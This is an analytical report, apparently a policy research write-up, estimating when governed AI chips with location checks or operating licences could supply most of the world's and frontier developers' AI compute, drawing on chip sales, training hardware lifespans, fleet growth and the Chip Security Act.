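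These early delays matter less over a longer period. Nvidia's installed compute quadrupled between the first quarter of 2023, when Hopper's share was 3 percent, and the last quarter of 2024. The formula predicts that chips added in that time would make up 75 percent of the total, and Hopper's share was 77 percent.

The crossover date also depends on which older chips the data include. In the sales estimates, which begin in 2022, Hopper reached half of Nvidia's total by the end of June 2023, nine months earlier than in the installed series. That date is too early because the estimates leave out A100s and older chips sold before 2022. Adding those chips would delay Blackwell's crossover by only about two weeks, since later sales were much larger.

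The estimate of Blackwell's sales is a bigger source of uncertainty. Nvidia's chief executive gave a higher count of Blackwells and a lower count of Hoppers than Epoch AI's model estimated. Scaling the estimates to his counts would move the crossover from early September to July. But if new chips wait three months to be installed, as Epoch AI assumed for earlier generations, Blackwell did not become the majority of Nvidia's compute in operation until around the end of 2025.

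Epoch AI also writes that older generations fall below half of cumulative compute around four years after their introduction. This is longer than the takeover times of 0.9 to 1.5 years because it is counted from the old design's launch and includes the time before its successor arrives. The A100's generation dropped below half in early 2024, a little under four years after its launch. Hopper did so sooner, after slightly less than three years.

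These takeovers are an optimistic guide to how quickly governed chips would spread, because buyers wanted Blackwell for its speed, and a location check or an operating licence gives them no similar reason to switch. Governed chips could match Blackwell's pace only if manufacturers put these features into designs that customers already want and stopped making chips without them.

Blackwell also had to overtake only Nvidia's other chips. At the end of September 2025, it made up 54 percent of Nvidia's compute but 35 percent of the world's. It had supplied 49 percent of the compute added worldwide over the previous year. If that share had stayed the same, Blackwell would never have become the majority of the world's compute, even though it had almost completely replaced Nvidia's older chips in production.

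### Most of the compute, a minority of the chips

By the end of October 2025, Blackwell provided 56 percent of the compute that Nvidia had sold since 2022, but only 27 percent of the chips. Each Blackwell counts as about 2.5 H100 equivalents, while the average older chip counts as 0.7. When Blackwell reached half of that compute in September, more than three-quarters of the chips were still from older generations.

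Part of the difference comes from the H20, a version of the H100 that Nvidia weakened for sale in China. Nvidia sold about 1.5 million H20s, which make up 16 percent of the chips in the count but 2 percent of the compute. They could noticeably delay a crossover in chip numbers but would hardly affect one in compute.

The installed stock also turns over more slowly when measured in chips than in compute, because the number of chips grows more slowly. By September 2025, chipmakers had delivered about 19 million accelerators since the counts began and were adding 2.7 million a quarter. At that rate, delivering another 19 million would take about 21 months, while total compute would double in about nine months if it grew 2.5-fold a year. How long chips last therefore affects a count of chips more than a total of compute.

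Compute is the better measure for estimating how large a model someone could train, but the number of chips matters more to an inspector who has to find every ungoverned chip or a customs office looking for smuggled ones. Older chips could still account for most of their work for a year or more after governed chips begin to supply most of the compute.

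## Which chips frontier training uses, and for how long

The turnover formula treats all the world's chips as one pool. Frontier developers probably hold less than half of that pool, and they choose which of their chips to train on. Developers trained the first large models on each of Nvidia's last two generations about a year after shipments began, and they have typically kept using recent designs for frontier training until about four years after release. Frontier training therefore uses both old and new chips for a time, and the governed share of frontier training compute could be higher or lower than the governed share of the world's chips.

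### How long a design stays at the frontier

The best evidence on old chip designs is a study in which Epoch AI matched its databases of notable AI models and chips. A model counts as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it was published. Epoch AI treats a design as no longer in use for frontier training once seven months have passed without a new frontier model trained on it. It chose seven months because, for designs from Nvidia's V100 onwards, 95 percent of the gaps between successive frontier models on the same design were shorter.

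| Designs | Number | Median frontier lifespan | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 and newer | 5 | 3.9 years | 2.3 to 4.5 years |
| Older than the V100 | 7 | 2.6 years | 0.6 to 3.7 years |
| All | 12 | 2.7 years | 0.6 to 4.5 years |

The newer designs are the better guide. Developers trained an average of 9.3 frontier models on each, compared with 2.1 on each older design, because they had moved to large industrial runs on a few popular chips.

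Five designs is a very small sample. If they were independent draws from a larger population, their full range, 2.3 to 4.5 years, would be roughly a 94 percent confidence interval for the true median. The designs are not fully independent, since the A100 and Google's TPU v4 were in use at the same time.

The study also leaves out designs still in use, which biases the median down because the longest-lasting designs are the most likely to be missing. Epoch AI found 14 designs that had trained a frontier model and analysed 12, so it must have left out two. The effect is limited, because even if both eventually outlasted all the others, the median of the seven recent designs would still be between 3.9 and 4.5 years.

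The seven-month rule can also date the end of a design's lifespan too early. One gap in twenty was longer than seven months. If gaps are independent, a design with nine frontier models, and so eight gaps, has about a one-in-three chance of at least one gap that long. Gaps are probably longest near the end of a design's life, when the rule matters most.

Epoch AI could not identify the chips behind 24 of 88 frontier models. It narrowed down the plausible designs and found that 15 of these models would make no difference, leaving nine that could. Adding a missing model could lengthen a design's measured lifespan but not shorten it, so this gap also biases the median down. The delay between the end of training and publication biases it up, but only by weeks or months. A median of four years, or slightly more, is a fair reading of the evidence.

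That figure measures when an old design leaves frontier training altogether. The design probably stops supplying most frontier training compute much earlier, because the tenth-largest model can use far less compute than the largest. Among all the models Epoch AI considers notable, not just the frontier ones, one recent design was still in use 6.5 years after its release. The median for nine designs was only 2.1 years, because many of them were never popular.

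### Whether the H100 has outlasted the median

The H100 first shipped in October 2022, so it turned 3.9 years old in about September 2026 and will turn 4.5 in April 2027. Its age alone doesn't show whether developers still train frontier models on it, since they may have stopped earlier.

The latest well-documented candidate for a frontier model trained on H100s is GPT-5.2, which OpenAI published in December 2025. Nvidia reports that OpenAI trained and deployed it on systems including both Hopper chips and the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs. That would give the H100 a frontier lifespan of about 3.2 years. This figure is uncertain because the Hopper chips may have been H200s, and OpenAI may have used them mainly for deployment. GPT-5.3-Codex, published in February 2026, used only GB200 racks.

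If no later frontier model used H100s, the design would have counted as finished in July 2026 under the seven-month rule, well short of the median. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed models is limited after early 2025. So there is no good evidence yet that the H100 has outlasted the median, though it may well have, since Anthropic rented a huge group of older chips in 2026.

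### From first shipment to first frontier model

Governed chips would have to go through the start of this process before they could supply any frontier training compute. Times in the table start from first shipments, which were in about November 2024 for Blackwell.

| Generation | Model and hardware | Published | Time since first shipments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Inflection-2, on 5,000 H100s | November 2023 | 13 months |
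| Hopper | Llama 3 405B, on 16,384 H100s | July 2024 | 21 months |
| Blackwell | GPT-5.2, on Hopper and Blackwell | December 2025 | About 13 months |
| Blackwell | GPT-5.3-Codex, on Blackwell only | February 2026 | About 15 months |
| Blackwell | GPT-6 Astra, on over 100,000 Blackwells | September 2026 | About 22 months |

Inflection-2, from the start-up Inflection AI, is an early clear example of a frontier model trained on Hopper chips. It is less certain that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex were among the ten largest models of their time. GPT-6 Astra surely was, since Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes its training run as OpenAI's largest, using more than 100,000 GPUs at the company's Stargate site in Texas.

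In both generations, a first large model appeared after about 13 months, and one of the biggest runs on the new chips alone came after 21 or 22. Two generations are too few to establish a rule. The gap of eight or nine months matters because an early model only shows that the new chips work, while the largest runs determine which chips supply most of the compute.

Part of the wait is the time it takes to install the chips. Nvidia was selling Blackwells in late 2024, but *NVIDIA: Grace Blackwell GPUs on CoreWeave* (insideHPC, April 2025) reported that CoreWeave was among the first clouds to run GB200 racks at scale. The article named Cohere, IBM and Mistral AI as early customers, none of which were among the developers with the most compute.

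The rest of the time goes to training and testing the model, as Astra illustrates. According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive identified the hardware as Grace Blackwell. (The article interprets his figure as 100,000 server racks, which would hold 7.2 million GPUs, but OpenAI's president spoke of GPUs.) At about 2.5 H100e each, 100,000 GPUs equal about 250,000 H100e. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, reached that size in late December 2025, about eight months before Astra came out. During those months OpenAI had to train and test the model, and it slowed the release to add safety tests. The new chips were therefore used for training some months earlier than the publication date suggests.

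Google can begin sooner because it can use its own chips before its customers do. It trained Gemini 2.0 on Trillium, its sixth-generation TPU, and released the first Gemini 2.0 model in December 2024, seven months after announcing the chip. But a developer doesn't always train its newest model on its newest chip. Gemini 2.5, released in March 2025, was the first Gemini family trained on the TPU v5p, which Google had announced 15 months earlier, before Trillium.

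The start of frontier training on Amazon's Trainium2 is harder to date. The New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, had the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s by June 2025, but it is unclear which Claude model was the first to train there.

No developer has announced a frontier model trained on Rubin. TMTPost (2026), a Chinese technology site, reports that CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle and Nebius are already running Rubin racks. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reports that the company, led by OpenAI's former chief scientist, secured access in July.

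So far, the public evidence of training on Rubin comes from small runs. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Vera Rubin Completes DeepSeek-V3 Training Benchmark in 4.14 Minutes* (2026) describes a test on 1,024 GPUs that used about 71 GPU-hours in total. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs uses that many in under three seconds. If Rubin follows the same timeline as Hopper and Blackwell, the first frontier model trained on it will appear around autumn 2027, and a Rubin-only run that ranks among the largest will appear in mid-2028. Developers who reserved chips early could be faster.

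### How fast developers' fleets grow

OpenAI is the only frontier developer to have disclosed several years of figures for its computing capacity, measured in gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts those figures into H100e. The last column uses the world totals given earlier.

| End of year | OpenAI's power | OpenAI's compute | OpenAI's growth | World stock's growth |
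|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | 103,000 H100e | – | – |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 386,000 | 3.7 times | 4.3 times |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1.74 million | 4.5 times | About 3.0 times |

OpenAI's compute clearly grew faster than the world's only in 2025. The figure for world growth in 2024 is somewhat too high because the sales count omits the oldest chips. Over 2024 and 2025 together, OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold and the world's about 13-fold.

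If a fleet grew fourfold a year and every chip added were governed, governed chips would make up half of the fleet after six months. In a world stock growing 2.5-fold a year, that would take about nine months.

But OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, so someone else may have used a chip for years before they start renting it.

Anthropic did this with Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis that Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, opened in September 2024. It began with about 100,000 H100e, reached 200,000 in February 2025 and had 280,000 by that July. Most of this capacity was in place before anyone ran Blackwell racks at scale, so most of the chips must be Hoppers. Epoch AI reported that by May 2026 Anthropic had agreed to rent the entire site and part of its larger neighbour, Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year, possibly at a large premium.

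Anthropic had about 1.19 million H100e at the end of 2025, so Colossus 1 enlarged its fleet by about a quarter, mostly with hardware well over a year old. Under a rule that covered only new chips, a deal like this would add substantial compute to a frontier fleet but no governed chips.

One deal of that size wouldn't delay the turnover much. If Anthropic's fleet quadruples during 2026, it will add about 3.6 million H100e, and Colossus 1 will supply about 8 percent of that. The delay becomes serious only if developers routinely rent old chips. Suppose every new chip is governed, but the chips a developer adds are drawn at random from all the chips in the world that day. If the developer's fleet grows fourfold a year and the world's stock grows 2.5-fold, governed chips would take about 18 months to reach half of the fleet, instead of the six months it would take if the developer added only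 new chips.

OpenAI's record is closer to the fast case. Epoch AI estimates that Blackwells made up most of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, compared with only 35 percent of the world's in September. Developers short of power have good reason to prefer new chips. But Anthropic rented old chips in a year when it needed more compute than anyone could deliver, and a similar shortage could easily occur just as governed chips begin to ship.

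### How large a single site can be

Old chips are most useful for frontier training if enough of them are in one place. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power in one AI data center has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. When it varied the dates and sizes at random to allow for errors, annual growth ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold.

| Date | Largest data center | Computing power |
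|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 H100e |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 |
| July 2026 (projected) | Colossus 2 | 1.1 million |
| November 2027 (projected) | QTS Cedar Rapids | 3.5 million |

At this rate, a site that becomes the largest and never expands will be only a tenth the size of the largest site two years later. Colossus 1 expanded, but it is now about a quarter the size of Colossus 2. Growth will be less steady over the next few years. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, so chips installed at Colossus 2 in mid-2026 would stay in the leading group for more than a year.

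Training runs use less computing power than the largest sites have. Astra's GPUs amount to 250,000 H100e, slightly less than Colossus 1. This comparison slightly overstates the Hoppers' training capacity, because GB200s are rated at 2.5 H100e, while Nvidia says that GB200 racks train the largest model in an industry benchmark three times as fast as Hopper. Anthropic could still probably do a training run close to Astra's scale on the chips at Colossus 1, if the site works as a single cluster. Epoch AI cautions that the largest data center is not necessarily the largest training cluster, and that developers rarely join several campuses for one run.

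By 2028 a frontier run may be several times larger, and a site like Colossus 1 would then be too small to host one on its own. Colossus 2 and the other million-H100e sites of 2026 would be large enough for longer, and they are full of Blackwells without governance features.

### How much of the world's compute frontier developers use

Epoch AI estimates the compute that five American developers used for research, training and serving customers at the end of 2025.

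| Developer | Median estimate | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million H100e | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The intervals for Google and Meta are wide because both companies own far more compute than their AI labs use. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to rentals and cloud products, and Meta uses many of its chips to choose what people see on Instagram. So far, Epoch AI (2026) covers only the largest American developers and omits leading Chinese ones.

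The medians add up to 6.1 million H100e. What share of world compute that represents depends on how long chips take to install. If installation takes three months, about 16 million H100e were running and the five developers used 38 percent of them. If it takes six months, about 12 million were running and the share was 51 percent. In May 2026, Epoch AI judged that the five probably had less than half. Cloud companies also run copies of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, which might add another 5 percentage points.

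The share has probably risen since. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, and its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, while OpenAI's is growing threefold. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that Anthropic and OpenAI will each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year, or roughly four times as much compute as in 2025. Together they would have almost 12 million H100e, about a quarter of the 45 million likely to be in operation worldwide, up from 18 percent a year earlier. If the other three companies' compute grew only as fast as the world total, all five would have about 46 percent.

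This growth can't continue for long without changing where the chips come from. In an illustration from Epoch AI, two developers that together hold a fifth of the world's compute quadruple their fleets every year while the world's stock triples. Their share reaches two-fifths in two and a half years and about four-fifths in five. Frontier developers can still outbid others for old chips, because others hold at least half of the world's compute. Once frontier developers hold most of it, they can grow only as fast as factories deliver, and nearly all the chips they add will have to be new.

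### What counts as frontier compute

Final training runs use a small share of a developer's compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute to serve customers and the other half for research and development. In 2024, final runs took less than half of the research compute, and the rest went to experiments and other research. Astra's 100,000 GPUs were equivalent to about 14 percent of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025.

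Suppose a developer uses 50 percent of its fleet to serve customers, 35 percent for experiments and 15 percent for final runs. Its fleet grows fourfold a year, and every chip it adds is governed. It gives the new chips to final runs first and to experiments next.

| Definition of frontier compute | Governed share of the fleet needed for a majority | Time after first deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Final runs only | 7.5 percent | 3 weeks |
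| All research and development | 25 percent | 2.5 months |
| Everything the developer uses | 50 percent | 6 months |

Only the last of these times is realistic, give or take the months needed for installation. No developer moves a huge run to a new kind of chip three weeks after the first delivery. The record for Hopper and Blackwell suggests that more than a year passes before the first large model appears. The timing for final runs therefore depends on when developers are ready to start the next big run, and hardly at all on how fast they replace their chips. Experiments are shorter and can move to new chips as soon as the chips are running, so new chips could supply a majority of all research compute before they supply a majority of final-run compute, although the table shows the opposite order.

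The developer might also use the new chips to serve customers first. Blackwell is reportedly four to five times as fast as the H100 at inference, compared with the threefold gain Nvidia reports for training. Rubin may strengthen the incentive to put new chips on inference. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that Rubin does more than ten times as much work per watt as its predecessor when running AI agents. A company with limited power could earn more by serving customers on new chips and training on old ones, which would delay the crossover for final runs.

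Training by reinforcement learning includes inference. A model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model to make successful behaviour more likely. Producing the attempts is inference. The chips that do it need regular copies of the updated model but not fast links to every other chip in the run, so older chips in other buildings can do much of the work.

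If two-thirds of a run's compute goes into producing attempts and the developer does that on old, ungoverned chips, governed chips supply only a third of the compute, even if they make every adjustment to the model. A meter meant to record all the compute behind the model would then miss most of it, but a licence on the chips that adjust the model could still stop the training, because attempts alone don't change the model. The licence would not stop a developer that had enough well-connected ungoverned chips to make the adjustments too.

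## When governed chips could start shipping, and what share of production they would cover

The takeover times so far are counted from the first delivery of governed chips. If Nvidia decided in early 2027 to add governance circuits to its chips, it could probably start selling them in 2029 or 2030. Their share of the world's new compute would depend on which other companies did the same. The four big American designers supply about 97 percent of new compute, but a law that applied only to exported chips would cover about a quarter of it.

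### Why new silicon takes more than two years

Engineers first describe a chip's circuits in code and simulate them to look for errors. They then turn the code into a physical layout of billions of transistors. Sending this layout to the factory is called tape-out. The factory makes masks for printing the circuits, then takes months to process the first wafers. If tests on them reveal a serious fault, the engineers correct the layout and the factory repeats the work. Mass production starts only after this testing and any corrections.

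Work on a security module like the one CNAS describes has to start early in this process, because the module needs connections to circuits that other teams are designing at the same time. It also needs unusually careful testing, because nobody can patch a flaw in silicon after the sale. Changing the die takes more than two years, according to an informal estimate based on conversations with semiconductor companies. The same probably holds for most of Nvidia's rivals, since TSMC also makes their chips. The estimate assumes that engineers already know what to build. On-chip metering, which Ansari thinks still needs research, would take longer.

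The circuit board under the chip is easier to change. By the same estimate, a manufacturer could add a small processor to the board within a few months, while new firmware takes one or two months. (Changing the memory is harder because memory is so scarce.) The added processor could, for example, record a fingerprint of every set of weights (the numbers a model learns) sent to the chip. Training constantly changes the weights, so it would produce a huge number of different fingerprints, while serving finished models (inference) would produce a few thousand at most. An inspector could therefore tell training from inference without seeing the model.

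An accelerator sold on such a board would count as governed only if it could not run without the extra processor, since the owner could otherwise remove that processor. Firmware on an existing die could enforce this, but an owner who defeated the firmware, perhaps with the voltage attack that Petrie and Aarne describe, could then run the accelerator without the processor. Using a board module is therefore a faster way to produce governed chips, but a much less secure one.

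### Rubin, Rubin Ultra and Feynman

Nvidia is already shipping Rubin and plans to release an enlarged version, Rubin Ultra, in 2027 and a new generation, Feynman, in 2028. The table shows which of these designs could still include a governance feature if work on it began at the start of 2027.

| Design | On sale | New circuits on the die | Extra processor on the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin | Now | Too late | Possible in later batches |
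| Rubin Ultra | 2027 | Too late | Possible if work starts at once |
| Feynman | 2028 | Probably too late for the first version | Possible |
| Feynman's successor | About 2030 | Possible | Possible |

The last date is an extrapolation. Nvidia's recent generations have come about two years apart, so a successor to Feynman would be due around 2030.

Rubin Ultra's schedule has been in doubt since the summer. In June, *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* (Shilov, 2026) reported that manufacturing concerns had led Nvidia to give up on putting four dies in one package. A week later, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) relayed a claim by the research firm SemiAnalysis that problems with a circuit board had delayed the rack meant for these chips. *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028*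 (The News International, 2026) put the delay at more than 12 months.

Nvidia denied the delays, according to Multiplayer.it's *NVIDIA smentisce le indiscrezioni sui ritardi di Rubin e Kyber*. Its chief executive promised "giant amounts" of Rubin systems but did not address the rumours about the rack (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*).

Even if the reports are right, the changes they describe don't create an opportunity to add governance circuits. Putting two dies in a package instead of four changes the package, but Nvidia may be able to use the same dies in both versions. A late rack delays the sale of chips whose silicon is already finished. A delay to Feynman would help only if it came while engineers were still changing the die.

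Work on Nvidia's Feynman seems well advanced. *Nvidia durmuyor*, from the Turkish hardware site DonanımHaber, describes a 2028 chip built from stacked dies on TSMC's A16 process. In July, Mujtaba (2026) reported in *Intel Foundry Securing Packaging & Wafer Deal With NVIDIA* that Intel was close to winning some of Feynman's packaging and wafer work. Engineers lay out a die for a specific manufacturing process, so if Nvidia is already settling on processes and suppliers, it has probably fixed much of the design.

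The schedule is also tight, since a change that began at the start of 2027 and took exactly two years would be ready at the start of 2029, after Feynman's planned release. Nvidia might still add the feature to a later version of Feynman, as it released the B300 within about a year of the first Blackwells. Governance circuits on the die could therefore plausibly ship in 2029 at the earliest, though 2030 is a better central guess. A board module might ship in 2028. All of these dates assume that someone decides to start in 2027, and no one has yet made that decision.

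### What current chips already contain

Nvidia's chips already have some of the features that governed chips would need. One is attestation, in which the chip uses a built-in secret key to sign a statement of its identity and the firmware it is running. Another is confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted so that whoever operates the server cannot read it. Converge Digest lists both as part of Nvidia's current platform. However, confidential computing alone does not let an outsider find out where the chip is or what it is doing.

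Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's GPU tracking tool, combines data from the server with the time that messages take to travel, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia supports the tool's attestation only on Blackwell and Rubin GPUs. It also cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that location checks based on timing are accurate to about 20 miles at best. Light travels 20 miles and back in about 0.2 milliseconds, so an unexplained network delay of that length makes the location uncertain by about 20 miles.

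Twenty-mile accuracy is enough to show that a chip is in Malaysia rather than China, but not to tell two neighbouring data centers apart. Knowing a chip's location also doesn't reveal who is renting it. Voltgrid repeats a warning that a well-resourced adversary could fake a chip's location.

A Blackwell chip with Fleet Intelligence comes closest to meeting the definition of a governed chip. Its signing key is in the hardware, and an outside auditor can check the signature. But the chip is still ungoverned, because it works just as well if the owner never installs the tool or later turns it off, so the auditor can verify only what the owner allows.

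If attestation alone were enough to make a chip count as governed, Nvidia would have been shipping governed chips since late 2024, and they would already make up most of its installed compute.

### Who makes the new compute

Coverage depends on which designers adopt the features. The shares below are for the third quarter of 2025, when the industry delivered 3.89 million H100e.

| Designer | Share of compute additions | Basis |
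|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61 percent | Epoch AI's sales estimates |
| Google | 21 percent | 0.8 million H100e in the same estimates |
| Amazon | About 10 percent | Calculated from total Trainium2 deliveries |
| AMD | About 5 percent | What remains |
| Huawei | About 3 percent | Calculated from outside analysts' counts for 2025 |

The first two rows are fairly reliable. They leave 18 percent for the other three designers, and the split among those three is rough. Amazon's 2.5 million Trainium2 chips are each rated at about two-thirds of an H100, for a total of 1.6 million H100e. The whole industry delivered about 16 million H100e between October 2024 and the end of 2025, so Amazon supplied about a tenth. Huawei's main 2025 chips would make up only 2 to 4 percent of that year's additions, based on analysts' counts, even if each were as powerful as an H100.

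Google's share seems to have been about the same a year later. If world deliveries grew 2.5-fold over the year, the 2 million H100e of TPUs that Broadcom shipped in its third fiscal quarter of 2026 would be 21 percent of them. Broadcom shipped half as much in the quarter before, or about 13 percent of that quarter's projected total. A single switch to a better TPU can therefore move the shares by several percentage points.

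### Which combinations exceed one half

No group of designers can reach half of new compute without Nvidia. If Nvidia takes part, the share covered depends on which other designers join and on how much China produces for itself, because a mandate from the US and its allies would not bind Chinese designers. The table varies the Chinese share and keeps the American companies' shares in the same proportion to each other.

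| Designers that adopt | China makes 3 percent | China makes 10 percent | China makes 20 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61 percent | 57 percent | 50 percent |
| Nvidia and Google | 82 | 76 | 68 |
| Nvidia, Google and Amazon | 92 | 85 | 76 |
| Those three and AMD | 97 | 90 | 80 |
| Google, Amazon and AMD | 36 | 33 | 30 |

These figures are slightly too high because Epoch AI's count omits smaller designers. The omission hardly matters if the share is 80 or 90 percent, but at 57 percent it could determine whether governed chips ever become the majority of the stock.

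An Nvidia-only rule could cover most of the world's new compute and still miss some of the largest training runs, such as those Google does on its own TPUs.

Chinese production is currently too small to hold the total down much. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that about 10 percent of all AI compute delivered since 2022 had ended up in China, counting both imports and Chinese-made chips. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. For Chinese chips to go from 3 percent of the AI compute added worldwide in 2026 to 20 percent in 2030, Chinese production would have to quadruple every year if world additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year. If world additions grow only 1.5-fold a year, Chinese production would have to grow 2.4-fold a year, which is easier to imagine.

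If all the American designers adopted governed chips, China could not stop those chips from becoming the majority worldwide. But the remaining ungoverned chips would not be spread evenly. A Chinese developer that bought only Chinese chips would have no governed compute, whatever the worldwide share. Only a Chinese mandate, or an agreement that included China, would change that.

### Laws that cover only exports

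If an American law applied only to exports, governed chips could never make up much more than a quarter of the stock of AI compute, far short of half. Epoch AI finds that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the US. The rest of the world has the other 28 percent, or about 25 percent excluding Chinese-made chips.

Designers might put the circuits in every die anyway, because a separate design for American customers would be expensive. But they could also disable the circuits in chips for the US market, much as Nvidia weakened the H20 for China. Under an export law, coverage could therefore range from a quarter of production to nearly all of it, depending on what a few companies decide. US buyers who dislike operating licences would presumably press for chips that don't need one.

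### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

The Chip Security Act is close to passing as part of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders agreed to add it to the bill, along with two other bills on chip exports. The last approval they needed came on 3 December from Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee chair, who had not backed the measures before (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. This year's was still a draft on 8 December (U.S. House of Representatives, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026).

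The Act would not require new silicon soon. The version that a House committee passed in March, which Rehman quotes, gives the Commerce Department one year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. The mechanism must use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law, which practically rules out a feature that needs a new die. If the Act passes in December 2026, exporters would have to comply by December 2027, using existing methods such as software location checks or site visits.

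Stronger mechanisms would come later, if at all. Commerce would have two years to study them and up to two more to require them, so a requirement could come as late as December 2030. The original bill of May 2025 allowed one year for the study and said that the department "shall" require any suitable mechanisms. The March version changed this to "may", which makes the requirement optional. If designers waited for a final requirement in late 2030 before starting on a new die, they could not sell the chip until about 2033. They could start earlier if they expected the rule, but companies that oppose it would have little reason to do so.

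In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the Act's basic tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Yet Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the Act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment. Foster's account is believable, since Nvidia announced its own tracking requirement less than three weeks later. But this kind of tracking involves inspections, company statements and location signals, so the account is no evidence that Nvidia could quickly build a licence into a die.

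The other two bills would affect coverage indirectly. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, giving Chinese companies more reason to buy from Huawei. The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines, which should make it harder for Huawei to supply those companies. In July, Beijing denounced the plan to put these measures in the defence bill (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*), which makes a matching Chinese mandate look unlikely for now.

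Nvidia's own tracking requirement for foreign neoclouds may have more effect than the law in the short run, though the company has not said when the requirement will start or which chips it will cover. The Commerce Department's new remote-access rules add pressure by requiring a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. A sales executive at a server company with a hub in Malaysia said the company would adopt Nvidia's tracking tool if that helped customers get approval (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

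### Shipping a feature and using it

A chip can carry a governance feature for years before anyone relies on it. To check locations, a regulator needs trusted servers near the data centers and a register of which chip should be where. To issue operating licences, someone has to hold the signing keys, renew the licences on time and decide what happens when the system fails. A mistake could shut down a working data center, so cloud companies would probably want long trials before accepting the system.

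Voluntary features can spread slowly, even when they are free. Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025 at no charge, and it covers about 100,000 GPUs. Even if all of them are Blackwells, they equal only 3 or 4 percent of the Blackwells Nvidia had shipped outside China by October 2025, and Nvidia has sold many more since then.

New number formats, which let a chip do more calculations per second, are a useful comparison for governed chips. Chips have to support the format, and developers then have to adapt their software and learn to train with less precise numbers. According to Epoch AI, past formats took three to four years to come into wide use, even though they could save developers a lot of money.

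Governance features offer most owners no such saving, so voluntary use could easily take longer. A legal requirement could make it much faster, since an operating licence can work without help from the people who write training software. If the features first shipped in 2030 and spread as fast as number formats did, they would be widely used by 2033 or 2034, but under the definition used here the chips would count as governed from 2030.

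## Forecast dates for a majority of frontier compute and of all compute

If governed chips start shipping in 2030 and all the big American designers make them, they will probably supply most of the world's AI compute sometime in 2032. Most frontier training would move to them at about the same time, although the fast growth of developers' fleets might suggest a much earlier date. The few published forecasts allow several years for new chips to replace old ones, but reaching a bare majority takes less time.

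### Four years for deployment

CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading chip firms could make on-chip mechanisms secure enough with 18 months to 4 years of technical work. The hardest part would be protecting the chips against tampering. The estimate does not include the time new chips need to supply more compute than old ones.

Ansari says the CNAS team estimated a further four years for "sufficiently widespread deployment", and gives a total of 6 to 8 years or more. The two periods add up to 5.5 to 8 years, so work that began when Ansari's paper came out in April 2026 would finish between late 2031 and spring 2034. Neither Ansari's paper nor CNAS's summary of its findings explains the four-year estimate or defines "sufficiently widespread".

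Under the turnover formula, with full coverage and no retirements, chips shipped over four years would make up 97 percent of a stock that grows 2.5-fold a year, 80 percent of one that grows 1.5-fold and 32 percent of one that grows 1.1-fold. Four years is therefore a sensible allowance for replacing nearly everything in a fast-growing stock. Reaching a majority would take far less time, unless growth almost stops.

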